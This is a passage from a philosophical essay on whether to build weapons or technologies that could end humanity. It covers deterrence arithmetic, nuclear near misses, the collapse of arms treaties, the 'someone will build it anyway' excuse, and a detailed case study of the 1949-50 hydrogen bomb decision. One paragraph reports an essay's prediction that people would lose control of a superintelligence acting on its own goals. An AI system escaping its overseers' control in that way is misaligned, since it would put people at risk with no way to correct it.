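At a risk of 0.5 percent a year, then, 81 years without nuclear war would be likely, but so would a nuclear war within the next two centuries. The record is strong evidence against a risk of several percent a year, but only weak evidence for 0.036 percent over 0.5 percent, because 81 years without nuclear war would be only about one and a half times as likely at the lower figure.

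The real risk has varied. Ord estimates that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. Spread over 81 years, that chance alone averages about 0.12 percent a year, more than three times the limit of 0.036 percent. But a war in 1962 might have killed far fewer than five billion people.

### Near misses

Close calls provide evidence we can't get from the absence of war alone. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. In 1995 Russian operators mistook a Norwegian scientific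 rocket for a possible attack.

Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, listed 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. If each had a one in 30 chance of ending in nuclear war, these cases alone would imply an average risk of about 0.5 percent a year since 1945. But one in 30 is only a guess. Defenders of deterrence can say that the cases ended harmlessly because the safeguards worked and frightened people double-checked. Critics answer that in several cases safety depended on one person's judgment. Both sides can cite Petrov's decision, because he was part of the system but could easily have been off duty that night.

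The evidence about these incidents also comes mostly from memoirs and partial archives, and governments have good reasons to keep quiet about others. Still, the near misses make it hard to believe Waltz's claim that the risk approaches zero, because his argument is about leaders who choose war deliberately and most of these incidents involved error.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The case for deterrence supports having only as many weapons as deterrence needs. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986, nearly six times as many as now. The great powers did not go to war as the stockpiles fell, which suggests that most of those weapons were unnecessary. Lewis noted in 1984 that a puny American arsenal had been enough to deter Stalin. Some American advisers argued in 1949 that atomic bombs were enough of a deterrent without a hydrogen bomb.

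No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the two largest. The United States left the treaty restricting missile defences in 2002, and the ban on American and Russian medium-range missiles ended in 2019. The last treaty, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. China, which never joined these agreements, had at least 600 warheads by January 2025 and was adding about 100 a year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A treaty banning nuclear weapons outright has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

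This weakens any justification on the US bishops' terms, because governments are no longer treating deterrence as a step toward disarmament. It also matters for premise 5, because a small arsenal that could destroy a few dozen cities might deter an attack with much less risk to humanity's future than thousands of warheads. A small arsenal would still be dangerous, since a regional nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine. But someone who believes in deterrence can consistently hold that it was permissible to build the first hundred warheads and wrong to build the next ten thousand.

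### Weapons that nobody can aim

Nuclear weapons suit deterrence unusually well. Their owner can aim them at a particular country, which will normally know who fired them, and they do nothing until somebody gives an order. An engineered virus that spreads easily between people has none of these advantages. It would reach the country that released it, unless that country had secretly vaccinated its own people. Investigators might take months to work out where it came from, or never find out. It could also escape from a laboratory by accident, which no threat can deter.

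Gauthier's argument applies even more strongly here. A government that threatened to release a virus that would kill its own citizens would be making an apocalyptic threat, which a rational enemy would have little reason to believe. A country also does not need such a virus to deter an enemy who has one, because it can threaten to retaliate with other weapons. Neither threat would deter a small group that wants everyone to die or has no territory to lose. Deterrence therefore provides almost no reason to build such a contagious weapon, though it may provide a reason to learn how to trace one.

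Quillette's essay extends its defence of nuclear weapons to artificial superintelligence. Most of its case for superintelligence concerns cures and wealth rather than deterrence, but the essay also says that Elon Musk and Sam Altman are racing to build it partly because they think the West's opponents must not get it first. A superintelligence that its owner fully controlled might deter an attack. But the essay predicts that people would eventually lose control of it. A system that acts on its own goals can't be kept in reserve like a missile, and it would then make little difference which side had built it.

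When Pope Leo presented his encyclical on AI in May 2026, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this with nuclear disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026). He wanted people to keep AI but stop using it as an instrument of domination and death and, as with nuclear energy, put it at the service of everyone. That distinction is harder to apply to AI than to uranium, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while the same AI model might help one person design a vaccine and another design a virus.

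## The reply that someone will build it anyway

People who work on a dangerous technology often say that if they stopped, someone else would build it. If they are right, premise 5 fails, because their refusal would not lower the danger. But the reply combines a historical claim, that technologies arrive whatever anyone decides, with an ethical one, that it isn't wrong to build something if someone else would otherwise have built it. Either claim could be true without the other. A technology may be bound to arrive within a century even if nobody else could build it this decade, and a chemist may be easy to replace on a project that his government could still cancel.

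### Will people build everything they can?

The best-known version of the historical claim is the technological completion conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Under this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained" through some possible technology. The idea is that research makes later research easier. Even if nobody funds a technology today, better instruments and wider knowledge may one day let a tiny effort succeed, or people may reach the same capability by another route.

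Even if someone will eventually build a technology, it may take a long time. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the mechanical programmable calculator that Charles Babbage imagined in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to reach it but never do so, even while they carried on with other research. Supporters of relinquishment hope for the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture against them assumes what those supporters deny. No period of restraint could disprove the conjecture either, because even if people went 300 years without building a certain weapon, a believer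 could still say that they would eventually build it.

Even if the conjecture is true, Bostrom says, people who obtain a capability may never use it, and the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws in force at the time, people's choices and chance. Sandberg even treats the conjecture as a reason for restraint. He thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive plants, because if people could have set off a chain reaction with household ingredients, civilisation might well have ended. Other technologies we could discover may be that easy to make, which is a good reason for people to work together to keep the conjecture from coming true.

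### Discoveries that people made twice

The main evidence that technologies are inevitable is that people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in 1922, though according to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked them for being imprecise about what counted as the same discovery.

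In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, suggesting that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, other scientists later repeated many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish left unpublished when he died. Merton (1963) added that scholars kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself.

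The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like these show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 percent. A study of protein structures found a similar rate, 2.9 percent, and the rate for American patents was far lower.

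Clancy then estimates how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if a researcher drops it. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. The annual chance may not stay constant, and it is higher for ideas that people expect to be important, because more people are looking for them. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is only 12 percent, but the chance that nobody does within the first five years is still 59 percent.

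In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's claim on 12,564 influential papers that later researchers tended to cite instead of the earlier work those papers built on. They treated two papers as versions of one discovery if both replaced the same earlier paper in this way, as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's papers on computation replaced Kurt Gödel's. They found that breakthroughs do come in multiples, but their measure can overcount these, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery. They also conclude that funding, infrastructure and collaboration still affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

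People can see the importance of a powerful weapon before anyone builds it. Soon after German chemists split uranium in December 1938, scientists in several countries realised that a bomb might be possible, and Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all did research on one during the Second World War. But only the United States, with help from Britain and Canada, finished a bomb before the war ended, at a cost of about 2 billion dollars. Multiple discovery is good evidence that other people will think of a weapon, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to build it.

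### When, in what order, and by whom

Technology is path-dependent if the technologies people end up with depend on where they started. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy borrows the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of rerunning the history of life. Gould thought evolution would take a completely different course. Clancy thinks technology would also turn out very differently. Inventors can combine existing parts in far more ways than they could ever try, they search haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead, often by accident, tends to stay ahead.

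Clancy also sees limits to how much technological development could vary. Perhaps only a few of the possible combinations are useful. Inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead, and they can discover the same laws of nature by many routes. He concludes that people can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually.

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the sequence is more fixed than that. In The Technium, he points out that ancient peoples on different continents, with little or no contact, developed technologies in much the same order, as we should expect when one technology depends on another, the way metalworking depends on fire. But Sandberg observes that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so their order is largely a matter of chance. People could have discovered vaccination before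 they began long sea voyages, and spared the Americas terrible epidemics. They could also have developed space rockets before nuclear weapons. Some people might then have been living off the earth before anyone could fight a nuclear war, which would have made humanity much harder to wipe out.

Sandberg therefore favours differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. People can follow this strategy even if they think every technology will arrive eventually. A contagious engineered virus might end humanity if it appeared before vaccines could be made quickly, but might cause only a bad epidemic if it appeared twenty years later.

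It also matters who builds a technology first. The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to beat Hitler believed this, so they could not consistently have claimed that it made no difference who built the bomb.

### What a five-year delay is worth

Suppose a team has designed a cattle vaccine that spreads from animal to animal. Each year it spreads, it has a 0.1 percent chance of mutating into a disease that kills everyone. If the team refuses to make it, another team will make it five years later.

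The first team avoids five years of risk by refusing. The chance of catastrophe in that time is 1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.5%, which comes to about 40 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. Even if the other team were only six months behind, refusing would avoid about 4 million expected deaths. It can therefore be true that someone will build the technology anyway, and this can still be a very bad reason for the first team to build it.

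The calculation so far assumes that the other team's vaccine is just as safe, and that the danger will end at the same time no matter when it began. Suppose that in 50 years doctors will have a drug that cures any disease the vaccine could turn into. The total risk until then depends on who makes the vaccine.

| Who makes the vaccine | Risk each year | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
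| The first team, now | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| An equally careful team, in five years | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| A more careful team, in five years | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| A careless team, in five years | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Nobody | none | none |

If the other team is careless, refusing nearly doubles the danger. A five-year delay isn't worth it if the other team's vaccine is more than about 11 percent riskier per year. But the first team should still refuse if there is a good enough chance that nobody else will make the vaccine. If the other team is careless, that chance would have to be at least 43 percent.

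Timing can also cancel the benefit of a delay. If nobody starts looking for the drug until the vaccine exists, and the search takes 50 years, a delay only postpones the dangerous period. The total risk is 4.9 percent either way, though everyone gets five more safe years first.

A team that says it should build the vaccine because it is more careful than its rival is claiming to make the world safer, and no longer using the excuse that its choice makes no difference. It therefore needs evidence that its version would be safer. Most teams probably believe they are more careful than their rivals, but when two rivals both believe this, at least one of them is wrong.

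### The chemist who can be replaced

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of replaceability in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. But if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

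Another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, examined the weapons scientist's excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He is suspicious of it because it would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else would always take the job. But he also finds it hard to refute, because he thinks we should judge acts by their consequences. On this view, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, an act that really makes no difference is not wrong.

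Glover doesn't think it helps to give the scientist the common reply, "What if everyone did that?" The scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if every scientist in that position did the same, the result would be no worse. If we leave out of the description what other people will do, asking the question can lead to disastrous decisions. A country in a nuclear stand-off might decide to disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be the only one to do so.

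Glover thinks it is better to look for consequences the scientist has overlooked. Someone who turns down weapons research can look for useful work instead, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Applicants who fail to get the job will only grumble about the shortage of posts, but a refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among other scientists. Refusing also lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to keep up the deception for years, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of life.

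He admits that these effects won't always be enough. An unknown scientist with a large family and little hope of other work might do more good by accepting the job. George is in almost exactly this position, and whoever took the job in his place would work faster. If consequences are all that count, George should probably accept.

Williams disagreed. He thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that George would lose his integrity if he dropped his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans changed which choice would have the best results. Glover compares this view to Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that people who refuse to do wrong themselves often leave others to suffer the consequences. He thinks we can admire a man who says he can't bring himself to do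 something and still believe that he made the wrong choice.

Glover's objection is very strong when all of humanity is at risk. If George's refusal made a catastrophe more likely, his integrity would be a poor reason for it. But the objection doesn't excuse people who build something dangerous for their own benefit. A man who stores explosives under a block of flats can't defend himself by saying that another tenant would have done the same. His neighbours can still complain that *he* put them in danger. The duty not to endanger other people for ordinary advantages applies to each person separately, so it doesn't lapse when someone else is willing to break it.

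People are also seldom certain that someone will replace them. Suppose only three other chemists could do George's work, and each has an 80 percent chance of accepting, whatever the others do. The chance that all three refuse is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or one in 125. If the weapon would kill 10,000 people and nobody could build it without one of the four, George's refusal would save 80 lives on average. If his refusal also made the others a little more likely to refuse, it would save more.

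### Harms that people do together

Another excuse for working on a large project is that each person's share of the work is too small to matter. This excuse doesn't depend on replaceability, and Glover answers it separately. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

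*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before, and that the least controversial explanation is that they cause great suffering together. The same reasoning applies to the more than 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, who together built a harmful weapon even though few of them could have pointed to the part they made.

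It is harder to apply this reasoning to people who can be replaced, because without them the harm would be just as great. In Parfit's example, two men shoot him at the same moment. Neither makes a difference, because the other's shot alone would have killed him. In 1984 Parfit thought that each man acts wrongly because together they kill him. But he took this back in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). He argued there that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together, and should judge each person's act by the results that person has reason to expect.

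This makes replaceability a better excuse in theory than it was on Parfit's earlier view. In practice it may change little, because a gunman can rarely be sure that the other man will fire and hit. If only ten chemists could do a job, each could truthfully say that the other nine are available, even though all ten could stop the project by refusing together. They therefore have good reason to talk to one another before deciding whether to take the job.

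The excuse that someone else will build it is also weaker for governments than for individuals. A government can't argue that its chemists are replaceable, because it would employ their replacements too. Only another country's project could replace its own, and if the government's scientists are years ahead, that can't happen soon.

### Building because others might

Governments usually say that a rival will build the technology anyway. Each side may be building it only because it expects the other to, in which case each side's project helps make the other's prediction come true.

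Parfit's draft includes a simple model of this. Two people each choose between two acts, which we can call building and refraining. The best outcome is for both to refrain, the second best is for both to build, and the worst is for only one to build. If both build, each does the best he can given what the other is doing, but together they could have done better. Parfit thinks that two people who both want the best outcome, and know this about each other, should have no trouble reaching it. But if someone credible has told each of them, as a joke, that the other will build, each has good reason to build too.

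In 1939 the Allies had reason to fear a German bomb. Germany had excellent physicists, fission had been discovered in one of its laboratories, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Albert Einstein mentioned the uranium in a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German physicists kept trying to build a small reactor but never got one to work. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that summer. The Allies spent the next three years building a bomb, and for most of that time they believed Germany was still trying to build one too.

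By Parfit's standard, the scientists who joined were not wrong, because they acted on what they had reason to believe. But their reason for joining, like Rotblat's, held only while the threat lasted, so they needed to know whether it still existed. The Americans set up a mission to investigate German progress only in late 1943, and it did not find convincing evidence that there was no German bomb until November 1944. Finding this out earlier would have been very valuable, though difficult in wartime.

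In the German case, the prediction was mistaken but not self-fulfilling, because the Germans did not start building again in response to the Allied project. The Soviet Union did respond. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers about fission. He guessed that scientists there were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. Soviet spies had already reported on the British research, and the Soviet government began a small project within a year. The secrecy that the Allies had adopted against Germany had helped convince the Soviet Union that it needed a bomb.

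The Soviet Union might well have built an atomic bomb eventually without the Allied project, since fission was public knowledge and its physicists were good. But it would probably have started later and worked more slowly without that project to copy and fear. The reply that a rival will build a technology anyway depends on what the rival would do if it knew the other side had stopped. The reply is a prediction that may be right if the rival would carry on regardless, but if the rival would stop too, the people who give this reply are helping to cause the danger they use to justify building.

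## A test of the arguments: the hydrogen bomb decision of 1949-50

In October 1949 eight American scientists formally advised their government not to build the hydrogen bomb, because it would endanger humanity. President Truman overruled them three months later. This is the only case in which a government's own scientists have advised against a weapon on these grounds, and it tests the replies to the restraint argument unusually well. Nobody knew of any peaceful use for the bomb, so its supporters could not appeal to progress. They had to argue that it would deter the Soviet Union, or that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Both countries built it, and the dates of their tests give some idea of what would have happened if the Americans had waited.

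### What the committee advised

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, which surprised nearly everyone in Washington. Within weeks some scientists and politicians were calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its outside scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to start one. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, which met on 29 and 30 October with one of its nine members away in Europe.

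The committee explained that, unlike existing bombs, the Super would have no limit on its power except the size of bomb that a ship or aircraft could carry. Its fuel would be deuterium, a cheap, heavy form of hydrogen. Once the designers had learned to ignite it with a fission bomb, they could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium. The committee expected a version carried by aircraft to be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb and to do damage over hundreds of square miles.

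Although nobody yet knew how to ignite the deuterium, the committee thought that a determined effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, draws attention to this estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to hide a moral objection. If anything, the estimate was too cautious, since the first test came three years later.

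The committee also warned that only an actual test would show whether a design worked. Governments can often research a technology and decide later whether to build it. In this case they could study the theory, but they could not be sure a Super was possible without building one.

All eight scientists hoped that the country could avoid developing the Super, and agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. In the same report they supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking for more uranium and plutonium, for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and for a test of the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. They were willing to study fusion, and even to use it in bombs, but not to build a bomb of unlimited power.

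### The two annexes

The scientists disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement by the chemist James Conant, the president of Harvard, that called for an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. They believed that "a super bomb should never be produced" because anyone who used it would be choosing to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and the radioactivity from a few very large ones might affect the whole globe. Because the bomb's power had no limit, they argued, it "might become a weapon of genocide", and reasonable people everywhere would see its existence as an intolerable threat to the future of the human race.

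They also thought an American project would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build a Super. If the Soviet Union ever used one, they argued, the United States could reply with its large stock of atomic bombs, to comparable effect. They thought Americans could set an example by refusing to build the weapon, which might put some limits on war.

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement in even stronger language. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and thought it "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" to start developing it. They wanted the President to say so publicly and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop or build such weapons. They thought the United States would very probably detect any programme that reached a test, even without inspectors. They too relied on the atomic stockpile for retaliation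 if another country broke the pledge.

Fermi and Rabi used the language of duty, but according to the main report they wanted the American commitment not to develop the bomb to depend on how the Soviet government responded. The majority weighed reasons, writing of dangers that "wholly outweigh any military advantage", but wanted an unconditional commitment. Even their position was not quite absolute, because straight after the word "never" they added that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the bomb until the climate of world opinion changed.

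Fermi and Rabi called the weapon evil in any light, yet made their refusal to build it depend on Moscow. The two positions can be reconciled because they saw a danger in the weapon's mere existence and in the knowledge of how to make it. If the Soviet Union built one, the United States could no longer prevent that danger by refraining. This reasoning might excuse building a Super as a threat, but not dropping one on a city, which they said no ethics that respects the individual could justify.

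The scientists were too pessimistic about fallout, as were the signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto six years later. The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission also accepted that perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union later tested many more than ten, which did serious harm but did not threaten humanity's survival. The committee was right that the bomb's power had no inherent limit, but neither country found much use for the largest sizes. So at the time, the case for premise 1 rested on what people might one day build and on physics that nobody had checked.

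### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, had proposed a "quantum jump" to his colleagues on 5 October. He thought the way to stay ahead was to devote as much money and talent to the Super as the country had devoted to the first atomic bomb. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied for it too. Teller had written to Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years" (quoted in Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989).

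McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, reconstructed the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that the Russians would not stop just because the Americans did. The Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, disliked the idea of a much bigger arms race and talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but he could not understand why they expected Stalin to follow an American example. This was the weakest point in the majority's case, and Bundy adds that neither man ever gave a solid reason for the hope.

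The commissioners split three to two against the Super. In November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), setting out what all five agreed on and where they differed. Lilienthal thought the programme would persuade much of the world that the United States had given up on peace, and encourage Americans to rely even more on weapons of mass destruction. Gordon Dean, who sided with Strauss, answered that a public renunciation would offer the Soviet Union a monopoly and might shake the confidence of Western Europe. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed.

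Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, for a recommendation. They brought it to him on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." He announced the decision that day. Until a few weeks before, almost no one outside the government had known there was anything to debate. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

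The Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, but that did not mean the Americans had to build one. Truman also needed to know what the United States would lose if only the Russians had the bomb, and the commissioners' memorandum suggested that the loss might be small. All five commissioners, including Strauss, accepted that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not let the United States destroy a much larger area in retaliation than more fission bombs would. They also accepted that very large bombs delivered by ship might threaten the United States more than Russia.

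This is because the area a bomb destroys grows much more slowly than its energy. The distance at which a blast knocks down buildings increases only with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys things about 10 times as far away, over about 100 times the area. Both annexes took this into account. A country with plenty of atomic bombs could destroy the same area by dropping more of them, and most cities are small enough to destroy without a Super.

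### If the United States had waited

Strauss believed that the decision came just in time. If the United States had started only after a successful Soviet test, he argued, it might never have had the chance to catch up. The dates at first seem to support him, since the Americans set off the first large thermonuclear explosion in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a bomb involving fusion only nine months later.

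York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, compared the tests more closely. The table follows his account, and the Soviet yields come from The New York Review of Books. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
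| November 1952 | United States | "King", fission only | 500 kilotons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", a fission bomb with some fusion fuel | 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could readily carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a lot of fission to burn a little fusion fuel. It was not a Super, because its designers could not make it as powerful as they liked by adding more fuel. It was probably no more powerful than King, which the Americans had built by ordinary methods. The Soviet counterpart to Mike came three years after Mike.

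York then imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice while the Soviet Union kept working on its Super. In his "worst plausible" case, the Russians still test it in November 1955, and the Americans begin a crash programme only after Joe 4 in August 1953. The Americans actually took about 33 months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same pace, they would have caught up in the spring of 1956, about half a year after the Soviet test. York thought they would probably have been quicker, because by 1953 they would have had better computers and the results of the booster tests.

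A gap of six months would have mattered little, since going from a first test to a large number of usable weapons typically takes years. Meanwhile the Americans would have had far more atomic bombs than the Russians, and the 500-kiloton bomb as well. Mike released 20 times as much energy as King, but by the cube-root rule it could destroy only about seven times the area.

York thinks it more probable that the Russians would not have built a Super until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans had built theirs, because they would have had no Mike test to reveal that a much better design existed and no fallout from it to analyse. At best, neither side would have built one before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. Both men took arms control more seriously than Truman and Stalin had, and might have agreed to stop. York puts the chance of this well below even, but thinks the benefit to mankind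 justified a small risk.

### Would the Russians have stopped or slowed down?

Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, did not believe that American restraint would have changed anything. In his *Memoirs* he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness, and taken advantage of it.

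Much of the Soviet record supports him. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes a September 1945 memo in which a Soviet physicist suggested using fission bombs to fuse light nuclei. According to Physics Today (1996), a Soviet weapons council decided in 1950 that a powerful fission bomb could not replace hydrogen bombs, because only hydrogen bombs offered virtually unlimited energy. So the Soviets wanted a bomb of virtually unlimited power two years before the Mike test showed them that one was possible.

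On the other hand, news of American work did speed up the Soviet program. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* recounts that in 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on American ideas about the hydrogen bomb. The ideas were so elaborate that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort and ordered a second team, including Sakharov, to join the work. In fact the Super still had a low priority in the United States, where the debate over building it was a year away. The Soviet leaders' mistake makes it easier to believe Sakharov's prediction that they would have distrusted an American promise to stop.

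Historians still disagree about how Soviet physicists found the design they tested in 1955. By January 1954 both of their existing designs had reached a dead end, and within a few months they had thought of using the radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, as Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had done in 1951. One Soviet veteran believed that the huge American explosion of March 1954 led them to reread Fuchs's report. An American veteran suspected another spy, and the historian writing in Scientific American thinks Sakharov worked it out himself. Nobody has found a document that settles the matter. American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb, as York expected, if either of the first two theories is right, but it might not have if Sakharov found the design himself.

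York's conclusion that waiting was safe depends less on this question than one might expect. If people needed a hint to find the key idea, the Russians would have been slow to find it without American tests to learn from. If good physicists were likely to find it once they looked, the Americans could have found it quickly after 1953. The dangerous case is the one in which only the Russians were lucky. York later gave some reason to worry about luck. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) reports his view that without someone as determined as Teller, people might not have found the design for 50 years. But even in the dangerous case, the Russians would have faced a much larger American stock of atomic bombs.

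Sakharov and York therefore disagree less than they seem to. York's worst plausible case already assumes that the Soviet leaders would ignore American restraint and build as fast as they could. Sakharov's prediction is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint, but not against the claim that the Americans could safely wait.

Bundy found York's argument persuasive technically but not politically. He thought that if a President had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead, the political damage at home would have been severe. A calculation that the United States would catch up in six months would have reassured few voters. This is a practical problem for anyone who recommends restraint, though it does not show that building the bomb was right.

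### The test ban that nobody proposed

Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly among the options he was given, but that his advisers left out a better one. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country carry out a thermonuclear test large enough for the other to detect in the atmosphere. Stalin would never have let inspectors in, but the agreement would not have needed them, because the Americans could have watched for tests with the methods that had revealed the Soviet atomic bomb. Both sides could have continued studying the theory, but since nobody could be sure of a design without testing it, a country that kept to the ban would have had no hydrogen bomb it could rely on.

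This is close to what Fermi and Rabi proposed. Bundy's complaint that nobody presented such a choice to the President is only partly true. Truman had all the parts of the proposal by mid-November, but nobody combined them for him. The commissioners told him in their memorandum that two of the scientists favoured restraint if the Soviet Union gave the same pledge, that the United States would probably detect a first Soviet test, and that Dean and Strauss wanted to talk to Moscow before building anything.

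Bundy offers several explanations. The scientists kept their advice secret, as they had promised, while supporters of the bomb lobbied hard. The Soviet Union had already rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and Oppenheimer warned that any weaker plan would cause so much argument inside the government that it would not be ready in time. Above all, Truman and Acheson deeply distrusted the Russians.

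York's calculation supports Bundy's case because it suggests that the Americans did not need to trust Stalin. If the Soviet Union had signed the ban and then broken it with a test, the United States would have been roughly in York's worst plausible case, a few months behind in tests but well ahead in atomic bombs. The calculation would be less reassuring if the Russians had secretly built factories during the ban, so that they could produce bombs soon after their first test. The Americans would also have had to keep a team of good physicists ready to work on a weapon that their country had promised not to build.

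The chance to ban the weapon did not last long. Fermi later testified that his opinion in 1949 was that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born", as Polenberg records in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, urged Acheson to stop the first test, because afterwards it would be too late. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum, and the test, code-named Mike, went ahead that November.

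### The scientists who changed their minds

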